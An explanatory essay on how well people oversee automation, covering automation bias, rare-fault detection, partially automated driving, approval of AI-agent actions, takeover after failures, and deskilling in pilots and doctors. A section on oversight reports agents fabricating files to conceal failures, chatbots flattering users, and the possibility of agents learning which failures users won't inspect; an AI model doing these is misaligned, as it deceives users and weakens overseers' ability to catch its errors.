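| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

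The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 3 per cent of them. The aided students also followed nearly two-thirds of the aid's six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. But they did better overall, because the aid helped them more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt them on the other 12.

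Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) give a different impression in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the published account of what seems to be the same experiment. They wrote that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the 100 events taken together. Which comparison matters depends on how serious each mistake is. If a missed gauge could destroy the aircraft and a late map report merely annoys a controller, five extra correct responses might not make up for missing the gauge.

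Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors well. The aid was right about 94 per cent of the time, but the students who used it guessed about 81 or 82 per cent, so they underestimated it and still let it mislead them. Skitka did find that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But the students answered those questions after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

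The experiment also can't show whether people who followed wrong instructions hadn't looked at the gauges or had looked and believed the aid instead. These are different problems for a designer, because a clearer gauge won't help someone who has already seen it and dismissed it.

Adding a second person to monitor the system made no measurable difference in another experiment in the same report. Forty-eight students flew alone and 48 pairs flew as pilot and co-pilot, with both members responsible for monitoring, and the pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the individuals. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which gave them a reason to look away, but real co-pilots have other duties too. All the participants were students, but Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias. That study had no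 pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Why rare faults are hard to catch

Even an attentive reviewer has trouble with rare faults, partly because false alarms can far outnumber the real faults caught. Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of which are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the faults but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound outputs. The reviewer then flags 7 faulty outputs and about 200 sound ones, so only about 3 per cent of the flags are correct.

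In general, if p is the share of outputs that are faulty, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p)).

In the example, h is 0.7, p is 0.001 and f is 0.02. Because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. The next table compares this reviewer with the same person reviewing a much worse machine, and with a more cautious reviewer who flags an output only when fairly sure. All the numbers are invented.

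| Reviewer and machine | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are real | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 faults, 70% hits, 2% false alarms | 7 | 200 | 3% | 3 |
| 1,000 faults, 70% hits, 2% false alarms | 700 | 180 | 80% | 300 |
| 10 faults, 40% hits, 0.2% false alarms | 4 | 20 | 17% | 6 |

Four out of five flags are real with the bad machine, so the reviewer has good reason to keep looking, but a reviewer of the same skill raises almost nothing but false alarms with the good one. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, finding seven faults takes about 34 hours, and colleagues may get tired of hearing about problems that don't exist. The reviewer might naturally become more cautious about raising flags, as in the last row. This eliminates most of the false alarms but lets twice as many faults through.

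Experiments suggest that people become less willing to report a signal when signals are rarer. In one that Klein and Feltmate review, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and participants had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. This happened between 2 and 36 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. When the larger disk was rarer, participants detected it at a lower rate and also raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of faults in a training exercise full of them will therefore probably catch a smaller percentage when only one item in a thousand is faulty.

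Judging reviewers by their overall accuracy is misleading here because it can favour someone who checks nothing over someone who finds faults. Someone who approves all 10,000 outputs without reading them is right 99.9 per cent of the time, while the reviewer who catches seven faults is right only 98 per cent of the time because of false alarms.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

Millions of people who drive partially automated cars, at Level 2 on SAE International's scale, are now in the same position as those experimental subjects. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

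The clearest finding was that drivers looked at the road less, and at other things more, when the automation was on. The difference was 0.51 standard deviations, which by convention is a medium-sized effect, and it did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had published only the studies with positive results. Drivers also looked more at off-road things other than the dashboard, so checking what the automation was doing doesn't fully explain the difference. Results varied a lot from study to study, and a few studies found no difference.

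The evidence on side tasks such as using a phone is weaker. Drivers did more of them with the automation on, by 0.28 standard deviations, but three simulator samples accounted for most of this difference. The difference on real roads was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. There were also signs of publication bias. But some of the road studies restricted phone use or had a researcher watching the driver, which would tend to hide the effect.

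Mental workload was about the same with the automation on or off, which casts doubt on the idea that supervising a car is easy and leaves drivers with attention to spare. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look around to raise their workload to a comfortable level. That would fit the underload explanation of the vigilance decrement, but the pooled studies don't test it. Supervising might instead be as demanding as driving, and drivers might look away for some other reason. The measures of workload also gave conflicting results. Drivers responded more slowly to a test signal with the automation on, which suggests slightly more work, but those who had a side task in both conditions said that manual driving was harder.

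Looking away from the road doesn't always mean missing a hazard, either. In one simulator study in the meta-analysis, people using the automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do. The meta-analysis measures attention and workload, not crashes.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and step in if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a mobile phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path.

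The board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators inadequately and for lacking adequate measures against complacency. Because the operator was using a phone, the crash looks more like the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in people with other tasks than like the fading attention of Mackworth's watchers. One crash can't show how much the automation contributed, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. But a driver who looks down for several seconds in an ordinary car usually gets some warning because the car starts to drift, while the Uber car kept steering smoothly.

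### Approving what an AI agent does

The programmer who had an agent repair a refund program approved a single request, to deploy the new version. Many agents ask for permission much more often, such as before editing a file or running a command. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Ironies of Generative AI* that generative AI moves people from producing work to evaluating it, which they give as one reason some users lose productivity.

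Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what they call approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is plausible, but they give no figure for how often it happens. They cite an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, an anonymous online guide to coding with agents, a working paper, and a 2013 study of people supervising unmanned vehicles.

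A high approval rate would not show that users approve an agent's work without reading it, because careful reviewers would also approve most of the work of an agent that is usually right. In the invented example above, the careful reviewer approves 9,793 of the 10,000 outputs, or about 98 per cent, and the one who reads nothing approves all of them. To measure unread approvals, researchers would have to record whether users open a change before accepting it, or plant known faults in the agent's work and count how many get through.

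There is better evidence about the shortcuts people take. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts resemble errors of omission, since a fault that the plan doesn't mention and the tests don't cover will go unnoticed. They are also reasonable ways to save time, because a developer who read every line with equal care would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. We can't tell from these habits how many faults the developers missed.

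### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people have to watch agents at work because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and some mistakes don't show up in the final output. But an agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than its user can read them, and the user has to judge the agent's work while depending on it to get a job done. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgments. As in Bainbridge's irony, they also get less practice over time at the work and at thinking critically about it, which makes them worse at judging what the agent does.

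They add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when they train or evaluate an AI system. If tired users approve any summary that looks fluent and confident, training will reward those qualities, and summaries will become even easier to approve without reading. An agent might also learn which failures its user is unlikely to inspect.

This is a position paper with no new experiments, and some steps in its argument have much more support than others. Decades of research, including experiments like those described above, support the claim that people monitor poorly under load. Most of that research used gauges, radar screens and simulated aircraft. Reading an agent's code is more varied than watching Mackworth's clock, so it may hold attention better, but a wrong line of code is much harder to recognise than a gauge in the red.

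The claim about lasting damage has less direct support. The studies Mitchell and colleagues cite include one of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and another that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Neither involved supervising an agent, and lower brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from failing to spot an error. Their evidence about agents relies heavily on users' own accounts of boredom and loss of attention.

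The argument that oversight degrades the overseer also conflates temporary lapses in attention with lasting loss of skill. Oversight can cause the lapses, but Mackworth's watchers recovered after a half-hour break, so they had not lost any ability. A programmer who has written no code for two years may have lost skill that a break won't restore. But if so, the cause is the lack of practice at programming, and someone who oversaw an agent in the morning and wrote code in the afternoon might lose very little.

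The feedback loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite evidence for some parts of it. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots validate users more often than other people do, and that users prefer and trust the more flattering ones. Other researchers have caught agents concealing their failures, for example by fabricating files. But none of this work shows a system becoming harder to oversee because its developers trained it on careless approvals. To test that, researchers would have to train one copy of an agent on approvals from alert reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then compare how many planted faults fresh reviewers caught in each copy's work.

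Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. The driving studies suggest another reply, that people can adapt to automation by monitoring it less. In two of the studies in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, only the drivers who already had experience with partial automation took on more side tasks when it was switched on.

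## How well do people take over when automation fails?

An operator who notices that an automated system has failed still has to work out what is happening and do the machine's job by hand. People tend to do this more slowly and less well if the machine has been doing the work until then. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot who has spent three hours watching an autopilot will probably handle a sudden fault worse than an equally trained pilot who has spent them flying.

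Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, through which a person acts on a system, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of its state. An operator with a working override button can still be out of the information loop. Wilson and colleagues point out that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, who published an influential experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995, were mainly concerned with information.

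### From active to passive work

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, students made a series of route decisions for a car journey, some with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. At one extreme, the students decided everything themselves, and at the other, the expert system decided everything. In three intermediate conditions, the system gave advice, acted once the student agreed, or acted unless the student objected. The system then failed, and all the students had to decide alone.

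Students who had relied on the expert system took longer to decide after it failed. Under full automation, the delay was greatest and situation awareness was lowest. These students still knew the basic facts about the journey, but they understood less of what the facts meant for their choice. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out decisions to passively receiving them. The students' ratings of their workload didn't differ between conditions, so a lighter workload probably wasn't the cause. The main effect was delay, though, and a delay in choosing a route is much less serious than a crash.

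If passive work causes the problem, giving operators part of the job should reduce it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested this on 30 students, using the ten levels of their own automation scale. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

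The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their decisions. They dealt with fewer when it also helped to generate strategies, which Kaber and Endsley thought might have overloaded them. But these results don't fully agree with those of 1995. Endsley and Kaber published a longer account of what seems to be the same experiment in 1999, and a later meta-analysis coded it as showing better situation awareness at higher levels of automation and almost no relation between the level and performance after a failure.

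### Pooling 18 experiments

Small experiments had disagreed, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 that had compared different degrees of automation, the measure that combines level and stage. They expected a trade-off that Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation would help more while it worked but do more harm when it failed.

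Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, and counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks, measures how far the two rankings agree by comparing every pair of conditions:

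tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on results).

Tau is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. Endsley and Kiris's five conditions make ten pairs. Suppose manual control had the best results after the failure, full automation had the worst, and the three intermediate conditions tied. Three pairs would then be ties, and in the other seven the more automated condition would have the worse result, so tau would be −7 ÷ √(10 × 7), or −0.84. The meta-analysis reports the same value for this experiment, both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness.

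Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the scores across experiments, with these results.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Probability if automation made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

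All four averages are in the expected direction, but only the benefit to routine performance is well established. The probabilities in the last column are for effects in one direction only. Testing for effects in either direction would double them, and only the result for routine performance would then be below the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also varied between experiments, with situation awareness falling with more automation in five, staying the same in four and rising in two.

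The ranks also don't show how much harm automation does. A small but statistically significant difference between two conditions scores +1 or −1, while a large difference that falls short of significance counts as a tie. The average of −0.34 therefore gives some indication of how consistently people did worse after a breakdown, but doesn't show whether they were 5 per cent or five times worse.

### Where the harm grows

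Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information, the second of the four stages, to choosing an action, the third. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

They explain this by the generation effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they produced them themselves. Operators have to keep track of the system to choose each action, but if they are given decisions, they can do without much of that knowledge until the automation stops providing them. They recommend that designers who are seriously worried about how well people will take over leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They reject the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because every increase seemed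 to add some risk.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch ran both with the same colleague. The figure may still be correct, but it is a small basis for a general rule about where to stop automating.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk for NASA, describes a robot-arm experiment that gives the rule some further support. Participants used three camera views to steer a simulated arm past hazards to a target. Some did this by hand, some had a line on the display that showed the right path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and then completed six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. In the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table,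 and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

The autopilot produced the best routine performance, but its users did worst on the seventh trial. The line alone also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong. People who followed the line still had to move the arm themselves, which probably gave them more reason to watch where the arm was going.

### Nuclear operators in a full simulator

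Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that evidence from students applies to complex workplaces, looked separately at the four experiments that did not use students. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine work, but military personnel who planned routes for unmanned aircraft did worse. Nearly all the other correlations were zero. These results give little support to the lumberjack effect, although only one of the four experiments measured performance after the automation failed. In that experiment, the degree of automation made no difference to how well air traffic controllers coped.

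In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning reported a more realistic study, in which licensed operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the equipment that relieves excess pressure. The crews worked by hand and with three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, they coped about equally well in all four conditions. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer the designers of such systems.

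Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant broke while the procedure system helping the operators kept working. A good aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to remove the aid without warning or make it give bad instructions.

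This objection is convincing. The nuclear study is still useful, because operators will often face a broken plant with a working computer, but it doesn't show how they would manage if the computer failed.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, and much of that is general knowledge of the plant. An operator could know that a valve's position matters but be wrong about whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have found a trade-off between how well operators did routine work and how well they handled failures.

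Some of their other points are weaker. They fairly noted that with eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference, but the meta-analysis has a similar weakness because it treats every nonsignificant difference as a tie. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' own ratings, which suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. But operators can feel out of touch with a plant and still run it well.

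Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to real workplaces. Wickens later described an experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfectly reliable until it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. The participants resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right. The drop was much smaller for the half who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which made the new conflict easier to see. So experience doesn't make people immune to a sudden failure. But the experiment can't show whether a higher degree of automation made the drop larger, because it didn't include the failure of a simpler aid.

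### When is more automation worth the risk?

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it isn't necessarily a reason to automate less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer has to choose between two versions of a system. In the less automated version, the operator and machine together fail in 10 per cent of routine cases and 20 per cent of breakdowns. In the more automated one, they fail in 3 per cent of routine cases but 60 per cent of breakdowns.

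Let b be the share of cases in which the automation breaks down. The overall failure rates are

low degree: 0.10(1 − b) + 0.20b

high degree: 0.03(1 − b) + 0.60b.

The two are equal when 0.07(1 − b) = 0.40b, which gives b = 0.07 ÷ 0.47, or about 15 per cent. The high degree of automation has fewer failures when breakdowns are rarer than that. This is nearly always the case, because most companies would never use a system that breaks down 15 per cent of the time.

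But a failure during a breakdown may be much worse than a routine one. If it costs k times as much, the threshold becomes

b = 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.40k).

When k is 100, the threshold is 0.07 ÷ 40.07, or about 1 in 570. The next table shows both ways of counting for 10,000 cases, with a routine failure weighted as 1 unit and a failure during a breakdown as 100.

| Breakdowns in 10,000 cases | Failures, low degree | Failures, high degree | Cost, low degree | Cost, high degree |
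|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 306 | 1,199 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 357 | 2,990 | 6,297 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 870 | 20,900 | 60,270 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 40,800 | 120,240 |

The high degree of automation has 100 breakdowns, about a third as many as the lower degree, but does about twice as much damage. A company that tracked only its failure rate would mistake this for a large improvement.

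A threshold of 1 in 570 is also hard to check before a system goes into service. Even a test with no breakdowns would need about 1,700 cases to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below the threshold. The threshold calculation assumes that both versions break down equally often. If the more automated version uses better technology and breaks down less, it could be safer even though its operators cope worse with each breakdown.

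The designer can't get the failure rates from the meta-analysis, because it recorded only ranks. Tests of the actual system could provide them, but the tests would need to include the first failure each operator experiences. An operator who has just been through three simulated failures expects a fourth, and will probably do better than one who has seen the system work perfectly for a year.

### Air France 447

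On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

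One co-pilot took the controls almost at once and said so. Within seconds, the other announced that they had lost the airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew could have held a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings came back, which they did within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot ever said that the aircraft was in a stall, and neither did the captain, who returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

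The pilots noticed at once that the automation was gone and took over quickly, but they didn't understand the state of the aircraft. This is rather like Endsley and Kiris's finding that the students who lost the expert system knew the facts but didn't understand what they meant, although the pilots had much worse information and far less time.

Being out of the loop was one of several causes, and a pilot who had been flying by hand all night might have made some of the same mistakes. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the right response to a stall. Startle and poor coordination between the pilots also contributed.

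One crash is also little evidence of how often such takeovers go wrong. The BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus aircraft of the same family had temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Those crews kept control, though they often didn't follow the official procedure either. Most pilots could evidently cope with this failure, but the automation handed over control with little margin for those who couldn't.

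### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than in aircraft, mostly in simulators. They usually time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or otherwise resume control after an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or other device.

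A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds. But an average is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because slower drivers need more time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at that speed when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and in 26 seconds the car would have travelled about 800 metres. Some drivers probably took longer because there was no hurry, so these times are probably longer than they would need in an emergency. The times are still useful for handovers that a car can predict, such as when it is about to leave a motorway.

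A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, as the Air France pilots showed. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared drivers who had 5 seconds' warning with drivers who had 7. Those with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally handled the situation less well. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering became stable.

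How well a driver takes over also depends a lot on who starts the takeover. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes cases in which the car hands control to the driver from cases in which the driver must take it back. When the car sounds an alarm, the driver at least knows that something is required, but if the car follows the wrong lane markings without an alarm, the driver has to notice the error before starting to take over. A time measured from an alarm leaves out that delay, which could be much longer than the takeover itself.

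Lu and colleagues also describe what drivers are doing, rather than what the level of automation requires of them. They rate a driver's monitoring from 0 (asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of the road). Two people in identical cars can therefore differ in how closely they monitor the road, and a single takeover time for that model of car would fit neither very well.

These studies also suggest a limit to the lumberjack effect. Lu and colleagues mention an argument that cars in the middle of the scale may be more dangerous than those at the top, because people can't stay alert for long while a car drives itself. The effect stops mattering at Level 4, where the car no longer relies on a person as backup.

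### Users of generative AI

People who use generative AI may be even less involved in their task than a pilot on autopilot. Someone who asks a chatbot for a report on whether to move an office can let it gather the facts, analyse them, choose a recommendation and write the text. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that this covers all four stages of automation at once. They point out that researchers established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working on bounded tasks, while anyone can use a chatbot for almost anything without training. They consider it an open question whether the effect persists, grows or changes under these conditions.

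This criticism and Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that most of the participants were students can both be right, because those students had practised the single narrow task used in the experiment. The evidence may be a poor guide both to nuclear operators, who know much more than the students did, and to chatbot users, who may know less about their task.

Under the four-stage model, we would expect people to struggle when a chatbot fails, because a chatbot that recommends a decision is well past the point where Onnasch and colleagues found the most harm. But their experiments differ from ordinary use of AI in ways that could make the harm larger or smaller. They measured performance after a breakdown in cases where the automation stopped working altogether, so people knew that they had to take over. A chatbot more often fails by giving a wrong answer that looks right, and its user may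 never find out. A user who has never written such a report also has no earlier level of performance to return to. However, most people who ask for a report are in no immediate danger and have time to check the figures or ask a colleague who knows the subject.

Researchers could measure the effect by having people do a real task for several weeks. Some would work unaided, some would use an AI system that only gathered and summarised information, and others would use one that produced the finished work. The researchers would then withdraw the AI from some people without notice and plant a serious error in its output for others. If the lumberjack effect holds, the people who had been receiving finished work should do worst in both cases. The study would also have to measure how much worse they did, which the 2014 meta-analysis could not do.

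## Do experts lose skills they stop using?

Airline pilots train to fly by hand but spend much of their careers monitoring a computer that flies for them, so they are an obvious group to study for deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. Pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do so. But the pilots as a group had lost much more of the mental skills that flying requires, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong.

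The 1971 result might not apply to airline pilots, who haven't stopped flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none still practised navigating by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned.

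The pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact. As they descended towards the airport without either aid, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, but mainly when some automation was still on. They missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and autothrottle running, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

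The pilots did worse when navigating without the flight computer. Nearly all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But seven misidentified the point where they should have abandoned the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

The experimenters also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, as they had on Air France 447, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

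Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills as long as they follow what the computer is doing. Another possible explanation is that easily distracted people do worse at such tasks however much they practise. The experiment had no earlier test to compare with, so these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Those who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, although their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

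In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand and measured how far each one deviated from the correct path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so a pilot whose flying had become a little rough could still do well, while an average deviation would show the roughness. It is harder to say how much of the roughness automation caused, because long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and would get little practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot.

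### What would count as deskilling?

Neither of these studies tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation. To show deskilling, researchers need to measure what people can do without the machine at both times, on cases of similar difficulty. They also need a control group of similar people who never had the machine, because performance can change for other reasons. The estimate is then

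effect of the machine = change among its users − change among the control group.

Suppose doctors had been using a detection aid, and the share of patients in whom they found polyps fell by 6 percentage points when it was off. If the share also fell by 4 points over the same months for similar doctors who had never used the aid, perhaps because their patients were healthier, only 2 points of the drop could be attributed to the aid.

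Researchers have to test people without the machine, because a good machine can hide a loss of skill. Ideally, they would also ask people to do their best in a separate test. Someone who does as well as ever when trying hard still has the skill and has only stopped using it fully.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021 and, as part of a separate trial, used it on some days and not on others. The researchers could therefore compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

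The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it probably wasn't just chance.

However, the patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

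Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Doctors do much of their searching as they withdraw the camera, and the study has no record of how long that took.

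With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the software only partly made up for it. A healthier group of patients would produce the same pattern. A control group of doctors who went without the software throughout could have helped to show which explanation is right, but the study had none.

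The secondary outcomes are only weak evidence against a real loss of skill. Critics also objected that these outcomes didn't clearly fall, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call hard to reconcile with such a loss. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth. This drop is similar in relative size to the one in the main measure and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a drop of almost half.

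Even if the doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an odd explanation. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and in the second period they did 648 colonoscopies without the software, only about a fifth fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be closer to complacency carrying over into work without the software than to a lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

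Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose that doctors with a reliable aid are reallocating their skills, spending less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure those things. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

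A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

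| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,075 | 28.3% |
| With the software | 1,088 | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 1,045 | 27.2% |

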